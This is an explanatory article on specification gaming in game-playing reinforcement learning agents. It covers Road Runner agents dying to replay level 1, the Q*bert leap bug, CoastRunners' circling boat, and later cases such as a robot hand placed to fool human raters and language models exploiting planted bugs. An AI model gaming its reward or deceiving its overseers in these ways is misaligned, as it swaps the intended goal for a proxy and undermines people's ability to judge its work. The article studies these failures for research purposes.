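# Safety versus game score in reinforcement learning: why score-maximising agents choose to die or crash

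## How a game score becomes a reward, and what dying costs an agent

Some programs that learn to play the Atari game Road Runner kill their own character on purpose because dying at the right moment earns more points than surviving (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, *Trial without Error*, 2017).

These programs come from reinforcement learning, a method that trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. At each step the agent picks an action and gets back a number, the reward, which in a game is usually the points just scored. The rule by which it picks an action in each situation is its policy. One play of the game, from the start to the point where rewards stop, is an episode. Training adjusts the policy so as to raise the return, the sum of the rewards over an episode, and it normally counts later rewards for less than early ones. How much less depends on the discount factor, written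 γ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. Giacobbe and Kroening (2021), in *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, define the quantity that training tries to maximise, the expected discounted return, as a sum. Written out term by term, it is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \cdots\right]$$

Here r_0 is the reward at the first step, r_1 the reward one step later, and so on. The expectation averages over any randomness in the game and in the policy. The value of a later state is the same expected sum, counted from that state onward. The formula has no term for death, so dying can lower the sum only by changing the rewards the agent receives.

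### What the test bed passes to the agent

Much of the research on such agents uses the test bed introduced in *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012). It adds a software layer to an emulator of the Atari 2600, a 1977 home console, so that a single program can play dozens of its games. The agent sends one of 18 joystick inputs and receives the game screen, 160 pixels by 210, and a reward, typically the change in score since the previous frame. An episode ends when the game ends, often when the agent loses its last life.

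According to Giacobbe and Kroening, the environment reads two fixed addresses in the console's memory, one for the score and one for the lives remaining, but only the score becomes reward. The Farama Foundation's current documentation lists the lives count as a separate field, info["lives"], which a researcher can use or ignore.

In a game that deducts no points for dying, the reward at the moment of death is zero, the same as on any uneventful step. *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay* (2016) gives an early example from Montezuma's Revenge. The agent learned to climb a ladder to get the key in the first room but never learned to avoid the monsters. The researchers attributed this mostly to the game's lack of negative rewards, and they had added no penalty of their own. In Private Eye, where some collisions do deduct points, their agent dodged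 objects that moved fast and unpredictably. The two games differ in other ways too (rewards are much scarcer in Montezuma's Revenge), but the agent was evidently able to dodge when it could lose points for a collision.

Point deductions can also lead an agent to avoid playing at all. Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues found that in Tennis, Double Dunk and Journey Escape, a baseline that took no action outscored every learning agent they tried, because it never lost a point.

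### The forfeited reward

Without a penalty, then, a death costs exactly the future reward that it forfeits:

cost of a death = value of the state before it − value of the state after it

On the last life the second term is zero, so an agent that dies loses everything it could still have scored. If it has lives left, it loses less, often much less. For example, in a game of three lives where each life is worth about the same number of points, an agent that dies early in the first life loses only the points left in that life, because it still has two full lives to play.

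Some deaths also earn points, which offset the value the agent loses by dying. The agent gains by dying whenever those points, plus the value of the state after death, exceed the value of the state before it. A policy that seeks or accepts death or damage for this reason is a kamikaze strategy.

Dying can bring an agent a higher return than surviving in two ways. The state after death may be worth more, as in Road Runner, where the agent goes back to a stretch of the game in which it scores well. Or the game may award points at the moment of death. In Centipede, when the player loses a life, the damaged mushrooms on the screen grow back and the player gets points for each one, five according to *Guided Policy Exploration for Markov Decision Processes using an Uncertainty-Based Value-of-Information Criterion* (2018). Centipede was the only one of six games in which a rival method clearly beat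 the one Dann and Thangarajah proposed in *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They suspected that these small rewards had led their agent to overestimate the return from dying, but did not test this.

Every value in this sum depends on the policy being followed, normally the agent's own. A poor player can expect less future reward than a good one, so it loses less by dying.

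### How far ahead the loss counts

Discounting further reduces the return an agent loses by dying. With γ = 0.99, a common setting, a reward 500 steps away is multiplied by 0.99^500, or about 0.0066. Atari agents usually act on every fourth frame, and the console shows 60 frames a second, so 500 steps is only about 33 seconds of play.

Suppose an agent can collect 10 points now by a move that ends the game, or play on and collect 1,000 points 500 steps later. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the 1,000 points have a discounted value of about 6.6, so the agent maximises its training objective by taking the 10 points and dying, even though its game score ends up 990 points lower. With γ = 0.999, the discounted value would be about 606, and the agent would do better to play on.

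The game score matters because researchers report results without discounting. Castro (2025) points out in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* that papers give the plain sum of rewards per episode, while most agents optimise a discounted sum, which is a different objective. He also notes that the best policy depends on the discount factor γ, so agents with different values of γ are, strictly speaking, solving different problems.

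Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) observed in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* that agents generally score better when they train on discounted rewards rather than with γ set to 1, even though the final score is not discounted. Dann and Thangarajah add that the most common type of agent, descended from the Deep Q-Network (DQN), tends to become unstable when γ is very close to 1. *Observe and Look Further* (2018) describes a change to the training loss that allowed γ = 0.999, which extended the effective planning horizon from 100 steps to 1,000, or little more than a minute of play.

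### Two training habits that change the price

Scores vary enormously from game to game, which makes it hard to train one algorithm on all of them with the same settings. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) dealt with this by clipping rewards during training, so that every positive reward became 1 and every negative reward became −1. The paper warned that the agent could then no longer tell a large reward from a small one. The widely used software library Stable-Baselines3 still includes reward clipping in its *Atari Wrappers*, and the experiments in *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) trained on clipped rewards while reporting raw scores.

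van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, showed that clipping makes an agent maximise how often it scores, whatever the amounts. In Ms. Pac-Man a ghost can be worth 1,600 points and a pellet 25, and to a clipped agent both are worth 1. The effect on the price of death follows directly. Imagine a death that forfeits a single bonus of 1,000 points and brings in ten awards of 5 points each. On raw scores the agent loses 950 points. On clipped rewards, leaving discounting aside, it gains 9. Centipede was among the games that improved most when van Hasselt and colleagues replaced clipping with a method that adapts to the scale of the rewards. That fits this arithmetic, although they did not look into the cause.

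Clipping rewards can lead an agent to play more safely. In Time Pilot, the agent with unclipped rewards learned to rush at a mothership, which gave it many points and took it to the next level. The clipped agent ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved. Van Hasselt and colleagues call the clipped agent's strategy safer, and it also scored more over a whole game. They attribute the difference partly to the short horizon that comes with γ = 0.99.

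As Saunders and colleagues noted, clipping also caps any added penalty for dying at 1, which may be far less than the return the agent stands to gain.

The second habit is to end the training episode whenever the agent loses a life, even though the game goes on. Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues did this in their 2015 work on DQN. In the sum above, this sets the value of the state after any death to zero, as if the agent had lost its final life. *Observe and Look Further* notes that this naturally makes an agent averse to risk. It should also remove the incentive for the Road Runner trick, since points from replaying a level no longer add to the value of dying.

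*Implementing the Deep Q-Network* (2017) goes further and says that the signal amounts to telling the agent to avoid losing a life at all costs, and that it is difficult to imagine a situation in which losing one would be the best policy. But "at all costs" is too strong. By dying, the agent loses the value of the state before death, which is finite, so a large enough immediate reward can outweigh the loss. If the rewards still to come are mostly negative, dying becomes a gain, and the agent will try to end the episode as fast as it can, as *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) observes.

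Training an agent as if losing one life ended the game does not reliably raise its score either. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, trained an agent on Montezuma's Revenge with a bonus for reaching unfamiliar screens. It averaged 1,127 points when episodes ran to the end of the game and 142.5 when they ended at each lost life. *Dopamine* (2018), which presents a research framework for such agents, reports that ending episodes at each lost life improves results in some of the simpler games but harms them in others, because the agent never learns what happens after it loses a life.

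Machado and colleagues recommended in 2017 that an episode end only when the game ends, not when the agent loses a life. Castro found in 2025 that ending the episode at each lost life is off by default in the popular libraries Dopamine and Gymnasium but on by default in CleanRL and Stable-Baselines3, and that this setting can change an agent's performance a great deal. In another variant, play continues but the training data mark each lost life as an ending. *Beyond The Rainbow* (2024) tested that variant and concluded that results with and without it are not comparable. Two agents trained with the same algorithm on the same game may therefore have faced quite different consequences for dying, so a reader has to check the settings before concluding anything from how often each one died.

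### Best policy, policy found, good play

Discussions of these agents often confuse three things that can differ: the optimal policy, the learned policy, and what a person would call good play. The optimal policy has the highest expected return of all possible policies. Nobody knows what it is for most Atari games. Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues calculated that an exhaustive search just one second ahead would take about 10^75 simulation steps. The learned policy is the one that training found. It may be a local optimum, meaning that no small change improves it although some very different policy would do better. Good play may have little to do with the score. Machado and colleagues mention agents that collect small rewards in an endless loop and ignore what any human player would take to be the goal.

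In their 2016 paper, Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues listed Road Runner among eight games with a "score exploit", a way to maximise the score without achieving the game's stated objective. They described such behaviour as optimal from the standpoint of the test bed, though uninteresting to humans. But Saunders and colleagues called the Road Runner trick a local optimum in which no human player would stay stuck, since the agent replays the first level only because it lacks skill at the second. If they are right, the deaths show that dying benefits an agent that plays the second level badly, not that the scoring rules favour dying. The Montezuma's Revenge agent that walked into monsters is a different case, because it gained nothing by dying and had merely failed to learn.

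When an agent profits from a gap between the score and what the designer wanted, this is usually called specification gaming. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define it as behaviour that meets the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one of their examples, a simulated robot arm was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, and it learned to flip the block over instead. They attribute such behaviour to how people specify the task, not to a flaw in the learning algorithm. If the aim is only to test algorithms on Atari games, they even consider it a good sign, because the agent has found a new way to meet the objective. It becomes a problem when someone needs the intended outcome. Better algorithms may make it more common, because they can find intricate solutions that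 weaker ones miss.

A policy's score does not show whether the policy is safe. Giacobbe and Kroening assess safety using safety properties, which label every state of the game as safe or unsafe. A property holds only if the agent never reaches an unsafe state. In the shooting game Assault, for instance, the player loses a life if the gun overheats from firing too often in a short time, so the corresponding property is that the gun never overheats. Return is an average over many plays, so an agent can have an excellent average and still violate a safety property in some of them.

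## Road Runner: dying on purpose to replay the first level

Atari released Road Runner for the 2600 in 1989. The player steers the cartoon bird leftwards along a desert road while Wile E. Coyote chases it. According to Farama's *RoadRunner*, the documentation for the version researchers use to train agents, the player starts with three lives and loses one when the coyote catches the bird, picks it up in a rocket or shoots it with a cannon. Trucks, land mines, cliffs and falling rocks also kill the bird. The documentation lists no point penalty for any of these deaths.

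The player earns 100 points for eating a pile of birdseed or steel shot. Luring the coyote into a hazard on the road earns 200 points if a mine, cannonball or rock hits him, and 1,000 if a truck does. The coyote returns a few seconds later, so the player can do this repeatedly.

The levels differ a good deal in difficulty. *Submission #6424* (Lobsterzelda, 2019) describes them in notes to a tool-assisted run, for which a player works out the joystick inputs frame by frame in an emulator. Level 1 serves as a tutorial, since the coyote never catches a bird that keeps running left. Level 2 adds land mines and pits. From level 3 the coyote can put on roller skates, and running away is no longer enough. After level 8 the levels repeat, except that a copy of level 5 replaces level 1. A player who survives therefore sees level 1 only once, and can return to its easy points only by dying before finishing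 it.

### How the agent profits from dying

Saunders and colleagues described the exploit in 2017, while testing whether an agent could learn the game without ever losing a life on level 1. Their agent used A3C, a learning algorithm that plays several copies of a game in parallel. They set the discount factor to 0.99 and divided all rewards by 100 instead of clipping them, so a truck hitting the coyote was still worth as much as ten piles of birdseed.

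The agent plays through level 1 and collects points. At a precise moment it lets itself die, although it could easily outrun the coyote on this level. It loses a life but keeps its score, and it has to repeat part of level 1. By collecting points there a second time, it earns more than it would on level 2, which takes it a long time to master. Saunders and colleagues do not explain why the timing has to be precise. Presumably a death early in the level would leave few points to collect again, while a death after the end of the level would make the agent restart on level 2.

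Without any supervision, the agent died on level 1 about once every 200 frames. That rate alone does not prove the deaths were deliberate, because an unskilled agent also dies by mistake. The researchers' attempt to stop the deaths provides better evidence. For the first four and a half hours of training, a person watched the game and replaced any move that was about to kill the bird. The researchers then trained an image classifier, called the Blocker, to imitate that person's decisions and take over.

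The early version of the Blocker kept deaths rare for a long time, but after 16 million frames the death rate rose to about one every 500 frames. Videos showed that the Blocker still prevented the usual form of the exploit, but the agent had found another. It ran along the very top of the screen to the right corner and waited there for the coyote to kill it. The researchers suspected that the Blocker failed because a bird in that position looked unlike the examples in its training data. After they spent 20 minutes correcting mislabelled examples and retrained the Blocker, the agent died about once every 10,000 frames.

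The death rate had also jumped a few times before the agent found the second exploit. In those earlier episodes the reward fell as deaths rose, and the researchers accordingly read them as ordinary failures of the Blocker. This is a useful way to tell the two kinds of death apart: if an agent is merely playing badly, more deaths should come with fewer points, whereas an agent that profits from dying can die often and keep its score up. The agent's return to dying by a new route, once the old one no longer worked, also suggests that the reward was driving the deaths. (A large penalty for each death on level 1 reduced the deaths without ending them.)

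### The arithmetic in a simplified game

An invented example shows the incentive to die. Suppose an agent has three lives, doesn't discount future rewards, and collects 2,000 points on a stretch of level 1. If it dies on purpose at the end of that stretch, it plays the stretch again. If it goes on to level 2, it earns 1,200 points there with each life before dying by accident, and it then restarts on level 2.

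An agent that never dies on purpose plays the stretch once and spends all three lives on level 2:

2,000 + 3 × 1,200 = 5,600

With one deliberate death it plays the stretch twice and has two lives left for level 2:

2 × 2,000 + 2 × 1,200 = 6,400

With two deliberate deaths it plays the stretch three times and has one life left:

3 × 2,000 + 1,200 = 7,200

The agent should not throw away the third life as well. That would end the game with a total of 6,000 points, and there would be no replay to make up for the 1,200 points the agent could still have earned on level 2.

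Write R for the points from one replay, L for the points that a life earns on level 2, and d for the number of deliberate deaths, which can be 0, 1 or 2. The total is then

$$R + 3L + d\,(R - L)$$

Each deliberate death adds R points from the replay and takes away the L points a life would have scored on level 2, so it raises the score whenever R is greater than L. Here it adds 800 points each time. At the end of the first stretch, an agent that plays on normally would score another 3 × 1,200 = 3,600 points. If it dies deliberately, it would score 2,000 + 2 × 1,200 = 4,400. The formula for points lost by dying therefore also gives −800, a gain of 800 points.

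If the agent gets better at level 2, L rises while R stays the same:

| Points per life on level 2 | No deliberate death | One deliberate death | Two deliberate deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 5,600 | 6,400 | 7,200 |
| 2,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| 2,500 | 9,500 | 9,000 | 8,500 |

At 2,000 points a life, the agent neither gains nor loses by dying on purpose. Once it becomes skilled enough to earn more than that, every deliberate death lowers its total, even though the scoring rules and the layout of the game are the same.

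The example also suggests why training can get stuck. If an agent that scores 1,200 points a life on level 2 gives up both deliberate deaths, its total drops immediately from 7,200 points to 5,600. To get back to 7,200 without them, it would have to score about 1,733 points a life on level 2. An agent that keeps using the exploit reaches level 2 with only one of its three lives, so it gets less practice at the one skill that would make dying on purpose the lower-scoring choice. It can still learn from that last life, but the exploit can slow its progress considerably.

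### Sightings before and alongside the 2017 account

Saunders and colleagues presented the exploit as already known, citing a 2016 paper by Bellemare and colleagues. An appendix to that paper sorts Atari games by how hard it is for an agent to discover a good policy. Road Runner is in the easy group, where an agent can find a high-scoring policy by mostly taking the action it currently rates best and occasionally taking a random one. This fits Saunders and colleagues' description, since an agent can die at the right moment by accident, collect the extra points and learn to repeat what it did, without planning the trick in advance. The appendix does not explain what the exploit consists of.

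Hester, Vecerik and colleagues also mentioned this behaviour in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (2017). They wanted to speed up learning by giving an agent recordings of human play. The agent first trained on the recordings alone, with an extra term in its training objective that pushed the value of the human's action above the values of the alternatives. It then played for itself, but the recordings stayed in its training data permanently. In Road Runner, the human player recorded five games, scoring between 8,400 and 20,200.

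For the first 36 million steps, the agent that had the recordings outscored a similar agent that had never seen a human play. After that the two performed about equally. Over their best stretches of training, the agent with the recordings averaged 50,200 points and the one without them averaged 51,688. A third agent, which only imitated the human, averaged 8,795. Hester and colleagues remarked that agents typically learn "a score exploit that differs greatly from human play" in this game. They probably meant the trick that Saunders and colleagues saw, but they did not describe the exploit or count deaths.

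If the agents did die on purpose to replay the first level, the human recordings were a weak safeguard against it. The extra training term applied only to situations in the recordings, and Road Runner had the fewest recorded steps of the 42 games tested, at 5,574. In other situations, the agents were free to pursue points.

Agents were scoring highly in Road Runner before any of these remarks were made. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015), a modified form of DQN scored 43,884, compared with 9,264 for the original DQN and 6,878 for a human. Such a high score doesn't prove that an agent is using the exploit. Bellemare and colleagues also tested their agents in a setting where each lost life ended the training episode, which removes the incentive to die for a replay, and their agent with an exploration bonus still averaged 50,646 points. To find out whether an agent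 is dying on purpose, someone has to watch it play or record when it dies.

### Whether the best player would do it too

Saunders and colleagues noted in a footnote that Road Runner does give an agent an incentive to avoid dying on level 1, but that their agents did not become good enough to learn this. They thought that no human player would stay stuck in the local optimum of dying to replay the level. In the invented example, their agent stays in the top row of the table, while a competent person would be in the bottom row.

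There is good evidence that people can complete level 2. Lobsterzelda (2019), in *Submission #6392*, completed all eight levels in under seven minutes without losing a life, and wrote that on level 2 the player need only keep running left and jump over the cliffs. That run was tool-assisted, so a person with a joystick may not be able to match it. But hobbyists also score well. In a week-long contest reported in Vocelli (2021), *Season 12 ~ Week 5 ~ Road Runner*, the best scores of 34 players ranged from 12,100 to 205,700.

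| Player | Road Runner score |
|---|---|
| Human in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* | 6,878 |
| Best game by the human in Hester and colleagues | 20,200 |
| Agent with human recordings in Hester and colleagues | 50,200 |
| Agent without recordings in Hester and colleagues | 51,688 |
| Median of the hobbyists' best scores in Vocelli | 71,250 |
| Highest hobbyist score in Vocelli | 205,700 |

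Of the 34 hobbyists, 27 beat the better agent's average of 51,688 points. The comparison favours the hobbyists, since it uses each person's best game of the week. Still, it qualifies Hester and colleagues' description of the agents' policies as "super-human". The agents outplayed one person who had recorded five games, but not people who had practised.

So Saunders and colleagues are surely right that the agents were far from the best possible play, but the best possible play may still include deliberate deaths. The invented example assumes that level 1 is worth rather little to a skilled player, and hobbyists' reports suggest it is worth more. In *High Score Club 9.22*, an older thread on the same forum, a player put the first level's score at 60,000 points, and much of the advice was about getting the coyote in front of trucks. In the 2021 contest thread, where Skippy B. Coyote (2021) also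 posted, a player called kermit73 had worked out how to make trucks appear more often and frequently scored 65,000 to 70,000 points on level 1 alone.

The best game that kermit73 reported scored 153,300 points. If level 1 brought in its usual share, some 83,000 to 88,000 points came after it, or less than 30,000 for each of the three lives. If a deliberate death let this player repeat half of level 1 at the same rate of scoring, the replay would earn at least 32,500 points, more than the lost life would have earned. This estimate is rough, and it depends on how much of the level the game makes a player repeat, which Saunders and colleagues do not specify. But it shows that a strong human player could have a reason to use the exploit too, because R can grow with skill just as L can.

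The rule above treats every life as worth the same number of extra points, but a player who never dies by accident finishes with two unused lives. That player could use them to replay level 1 without losing anything. If the game had a time limit, the choice would depend on whether a minute on level 1 earns more than a minute on the later levels. The exploit is evidence of what training found for an agent with a particular weakness. Nobody has worked out the best policy, which may or may not include deliberate deaths.

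The hobbyists' trick with the trucks also shows more clearly how much the agents were missing. The agents in Hester and colleagues' experiment earned less in a whole game than kermit73 often did on the first level. This may be partly because Hester and colleagues replaced each reward with the logarithm of one plus its size, which turns the 100 points for a pile of birdseed into about 4.6 and the 1,000 points for a truck into about 6.9. A truck was then worth only one and a half piles of birdseed, so the agents had little reason to look for one. The change in rewards cannot explain the behaviour of Saunders and colleagues' agent, for which a truck kept its full value.

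Starting Road Runner on level 2 could separate an agent's skill from its incentive to die, because the agent would have no first level to return to. If an agent that dies constantly on level 1 survived well on level 2, lack of skill could not fully explain its deaths. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) compares how several kinds of agent score on Atari games and on altered versions of them, including versions set to a particular level. Small alterations can greatly lower scores. In Bank Heist, five kinds of agent scored between 388 and 1,319 points on the original game but zero on a version with two police cars.

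## Q*bert and CoastRunners: scoring through repeated deaths and crashes

The Road Runner agent could gain points from only a few deaths in each game, because each one used up a life. In two other well-known cases, an agent found a harmful way to score that it could repeat for as long as the episode lasted. The agent in the Atari game Q*bert kept jumping off the playing field, and the one in CoastRunners kept crashing its racing boat.

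### The leap off the pyramid

In Q*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes, changing each cube's colour by landing on it, while a snake called Coily chases them. The instruction manual by Parker Brothers (1988) lists 25 points for each cube changed to the right colour, 500 for luring Coily off the pyramid and 3,100 for completing a round. The usual way to lure Coily off is to jump onto a floating disc beside the pyramid. The disc carries the player back to the top, while Coily leaps after them and falls.

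Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, trained agents on Q*bert and seven other games with an evolution strategy, which improves a policy by random variation and selection. Their policy was a neural network with about 1.7 million adjustable numbers. In each round of training, the program made 798 randomly altered versions of the network and had each one play a game. It then averaged the 50 highest-scoring versions, giving more weight to the better ones, and started the next round from that average.

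This method selects on the score of a whole game, so it needs no discount factor. The researchers also left the rewards unclipped and let each episode run through all the lives, so that agents could learn strategies spanning several lives. The agents were optimising the plain game score over up to 25,000 steps.

One agent collected some points at the start and then stopped trying to complete the level. It waited until Coily was right beside it and jumped off the pyramid. Coily followed and died, the agent collected the points, and it repeated the cycle.

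### Who pays for the lost life

In a February 2018 preprint, Chrabaszcz and colleagues explained that in this loop the agent loses a life but earns enough points from the enemy's death to gain another. The BBC repeated this explanation in *AI finds novel way to beat classic Q\*bert Atari video game*.

The game's rules contradict that claim. According to the Parker Brothers manual, the player gets an extra life after the first five completed rounds and another for every four rounds after that, but never for points. An agent that stays on the first pyramid would have only the lives it started with, which is four according to Arcade History's page on the Atari 2600 version. If it lost a life with every leap, it could leap four times and collect at most 2,000 points for Coily before the game ended.

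Later in 2018, the researchers corrected their account, saying that the game does not count the fall as a lost life when Coily follows closely enough. They did not know why. Players had found this bug too. The reference site Atari Compendium describes a version in which the player jumps off the top of the pyramid to the right. It says a player can use this to push the score past 100,000, where the counter starts again, without leaving the first pyramid. It credits the Freiburg researchers with a variant in which the player jumps off to the left from one block lower. In a forum thread started by mckafka99 (2018), one player wrote that the trick works every time.

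After the leap, the agent is back on the same pyramid with the same number of lives, so its state is worth about as much as before. By the formula for the value lost in a death, the agent therefore loses almost nothing by leaping, and it gains 500 points. Two hundred leaps earn 100,000 points, and only the step limit stops the agent from continuing.

The original explanation could have worked in a game with different rules. If a game gave an extra life for every B points, each leap would lose the agent one life and earn it 500/B of a new one. The agent could therefore replace the lives it lost only if B were 500 or less. With an extra life every 10,000 points, it would lose 20 lives for each one it earned.

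Even with the bug, the loop is not obviously the best way to play. The Atari 2600 pyramid has six rows, so 21 cubes, worth 525 points on the first round. The completion bonus raises the total to 3,625 points, slightly more than seven leaps earn. A player who could clear rounds quickly might well outscore the loop. Chrabaszcz and colleagues give no separate score for the loop, so how much the agent gained or lost by staying in it is unknown.

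Subtracting points for every lost life, or ending the training episode whenever the agent loses one, should not affect this loop, because the game registers no loss. The agent would satisfy the safety property "the agent never loses a life" even while jumping off the pyramid every few seconds.

### The blinking platforms

*Back to Basics* reports another exploit in the same game. It is easily confused with this one but involves no deaths. An agent completed the first level and then hopped around seemingly at random. The game failed to advance to the next round, the platforms began to blink, and the score rose to nearly a million points within the time limit.

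This glitch, not the leaping, produced the study's most striking result, an average of 263,242 points over 30 test games. The same network triggered it in only eight of those games, and those eight scores of nearly a million points each account for almost all of the average. Players later reproduced the glitch on a real console, where, according to Atari Compendium, it requires a slight pause before the first jump after the round ends.

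### The boat that never finishes

CoastRunners is a browser-based boat-racing game. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), an OpenAI blog post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes an agent the company trained to play it. Players score by hitting targets along the route and get no points directly for progress around the course, though most people take the aim to be finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats.

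OpenAI included CoastRunners in an internal benchmark for racing games, assuming that the score would reflect how well an agent raced. That assumption is fair for an agent that races, because a boat following the course passes targets on its way, and passes more of them the further it gets. But an agent in training also tries policies that do not involve racing, and the score may not reflect its progress in the race when it does.

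The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap so that it arrived just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, ran into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It scored on average 20 percent higher than human players, and higher than is possible by completing the course normally. The post gives neither the raw scores nor the number of people who played, so it is hard to know how good those players were.

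As an invented example, suppose the course has 100 targets worth 10 points each, and a lap of the lagoon takes five seconds and earns 30 points. A boat that hits every target and finishes gets 1,000 points and then earns nothing more. After 200 seconds, a circling boat has done 40 laps and earned 1,200 points, 20 percent more than the boat that finished. If the game ended after 150 seconds, the circling boat would have only 900.

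The scoring rule therefore pays for circling only in combination with a particular layout and a long enough game. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of such anecdotes, make a similar point: with the targets placed a little differently, or without the lagoon, the agent would probably not have gone round in circles. (They wrongly describe CoastRunners as an Atari game.)

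Krakovna and colleagues classify the points for targets as a shaping reward, meaning an extra reward that guides an agent towards a goal it would otherwise rarely reach. Such rewards can change which policy is optimal unless they are "potential-based". A designer makes them so by assigning each state a number Φ, its potential, and setting the extra reward for each step to

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(\text{next state}) - \Phi(\text{current state})$$

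If Φ measures progress along the course and γ is 1, a boat gains points by moving forward and loses the same number by moving back. The gains and losses cancel over any closed loop, so a lap of the lagoon earns nothing. The targets in CoastRunners, by contrast, give points again on every lap and never deduct any. Krakovna and colleagues' description doesn't quite fit, though, because OpenAI mentions no separate reward for finishing, so the points for targets seem to have been the agent's whole objective.

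Any source of points that refills can lead to the same kind of loop. Dharna and colleagues describe agents in the strategy game StarCraft II that earned reward for damaging enemy units, including their shields. When units could regenerate their shields, the agents learned to leave them alive, wait for the shields to recover and then damage them again.

### Harm as a means and harm as a by-product

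In Q*bert, the agent's jump earns 500 points because it causes Coily's death, so an agent that stops jumping loses those points. In CoastRunners, the fires and collisions earn nothing. The agent would score just as much if it circled without hitting anyone, and possibly more if collisions slow it down. It keeps crashing because crashes don't lower its score, or lower it too little for training to remove them.

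This difference determines what a penalty for harm can achieve. If a researcher deducts p points for each fall from the pyramid, jumping off earns 500 − p points. Once p exceeds 500, the agent has no reason to jump, so the penalty removes both the harm and the exploit.

Penalising crashes can stop the boat from crashing without making it finish the race. In the invented example, suppose the agent crashes once per lap. If it loses 4 points per crash, its 40 laps bring in 1,040 points, which still beats finishing. If it loses 6, they bring in 960, and finishing is better. But an agent that learns to circle without crashing keeps all 1,200 points however large the penalty is, so it would still never finish.

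The Q*bert agent would therefore lose 500 points for each leap it avoided, minus whatever it could earn by playing normally in that time. By contrast, the boat might lose no points by avoiding collisions, or even gain some, although OpenAI did not test this.

In a more recent case, an agent playing NetHack, a text-based dungeon game, earned its reward by impairing its own character, much as the Q*bert agent earns its reward by falling. Dharna and colleagues report that the agent was meant to descend several levels and find a character called the Oracle. Instead it stayed on the first level, where it hunted down and ate a creature called a yellow mold. This made its character hallucinate, so every monster on the screen kept changing its appearance at random. When a monster beside the agent happened to look like the Oracle, the environment gave the reward. The agent "succeeded" 40 percent of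 the time this way.

Many crashes hinder scoring. In the driving game Enduro, most of Chrabaszcz and colleagues' agents kept to the middle of the road, accelerated, and occasionally hit the car in front and bounced back, which lost them progress. The researchers attributed these collisions to an easily reached local optimum. Steering straight ahead scores far better than driving at random, and the agents had trouble learning anything better.

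### OpenAI's remedies and their weaknesses

Clark and Amodei suggested three approaches besides designing rewards more carefully. The first was learning from human demonstrations. Nearly everyone who plays CoastRunners tries to finish the race, so an agent that imitates people would too. The second was human feedback, in which a person rates the agent's episodes or shares control with it. They thought a very small amount of feedback might have stopped the circling. The third was transfer learning, in which an agent trains on many similar games and infers a "common sense" reward from them. That reward would probably favour finishing, because most racing games reward it.

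They warned that all of these might have shortcomings, but explained only those of transfer learning. An agent trained on racing games with a small penalty for leaving the road might wrongly conclude that leaving the road hardly matters in a new setting where the stakes are higher. If a neural network infers the reward, it may also assign high values to odd situations that don't correspond to anything people want, and an agent could seek those out.

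Later work exposed weaknesses in the other two. In a 2017 experiment that Dharna and colleagues retell, people judged from video clips whether a robot hand was grasping an object. The agent learned to place the hand between the camera and the object, so the hand only appeared to be holding it. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge. Human feedback would very likely have worked on the boat, since anyone watching can see that it is going in circles, but it is less reliable when the person cannot see what matters.

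Human demonstrations do not always prevent exploits. They did not keep the Road Runner agent from its high-scoring exploit. In Minecraft, according to Dharna and colleagues, OpenAI first trained an agent to imitate a huge collection of human gameplay and then trained it further on rewards for obtaining items. The agent found a way to make an item appear in its inventory without crafting it, which earned the reward but left it with an item it could not use to make anything else. A version that had imitated only the first few minutes of human games, in which players reliably make the basic tools, did not learn this exploit. It seems to matter how thoroughly the recordings cover the situation in which the exploit arises, and more recordings alone may not help.

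### How often agents take such shortcuts

Anecdotes cannot show how common this behaviour is. In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) tried to measure the frequency of reward hacking, a broad term that includes specification gaming. Their study covered five learning algorithms and 15 environments, five of them Atari games. Three experts labelled 2,156 episodes and found reward hacking in 21.3 percent of them, and in 28.7 percent of the Atari episodes.

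These figures do not deserve much trust. The study reports 15,247 episodes from ten runs of each combination. If every algorithm ran in every environment, each run had only about 20 episodes, yet the hacking supposedly emerged between episodes 200 and 800. In one place the paper describes all 2,156 labelled episodes as free of hacking, which contradicts its main result. The paper's own detectors classified the other 13,091. For Atari it defines the "true objective" only as "game completion metrics", so it is unclear what counted as hacking in a game like Pong.

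A later paper by Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, adds to the doubts. It describes its detection method differently but reports exactly the same accuracy as before for the same number of expert-labelled episodes: 78.4 percent of the flagged episodes were real cases, and the method caught 81.7 percent of all cases. Two different methods would be unlikely to produce results that match to the decimal.

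Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) used a sounder design in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*. They planted exploits in 21 text-based games, such as a hidden file with the solution or a bug in the game's code, and had software record each use. Twelve language models played every game in five sessions, three times per session. On average, a model used an exploit in 17.2 percent of sessions, ranging from 8.5 to 28.5 percent. The rate also depended heavily on the type of exploit. Models exploited bugs in the code in 34.8 percent of sessions but tampered with an opponent's instructions in only 3.8 percent.

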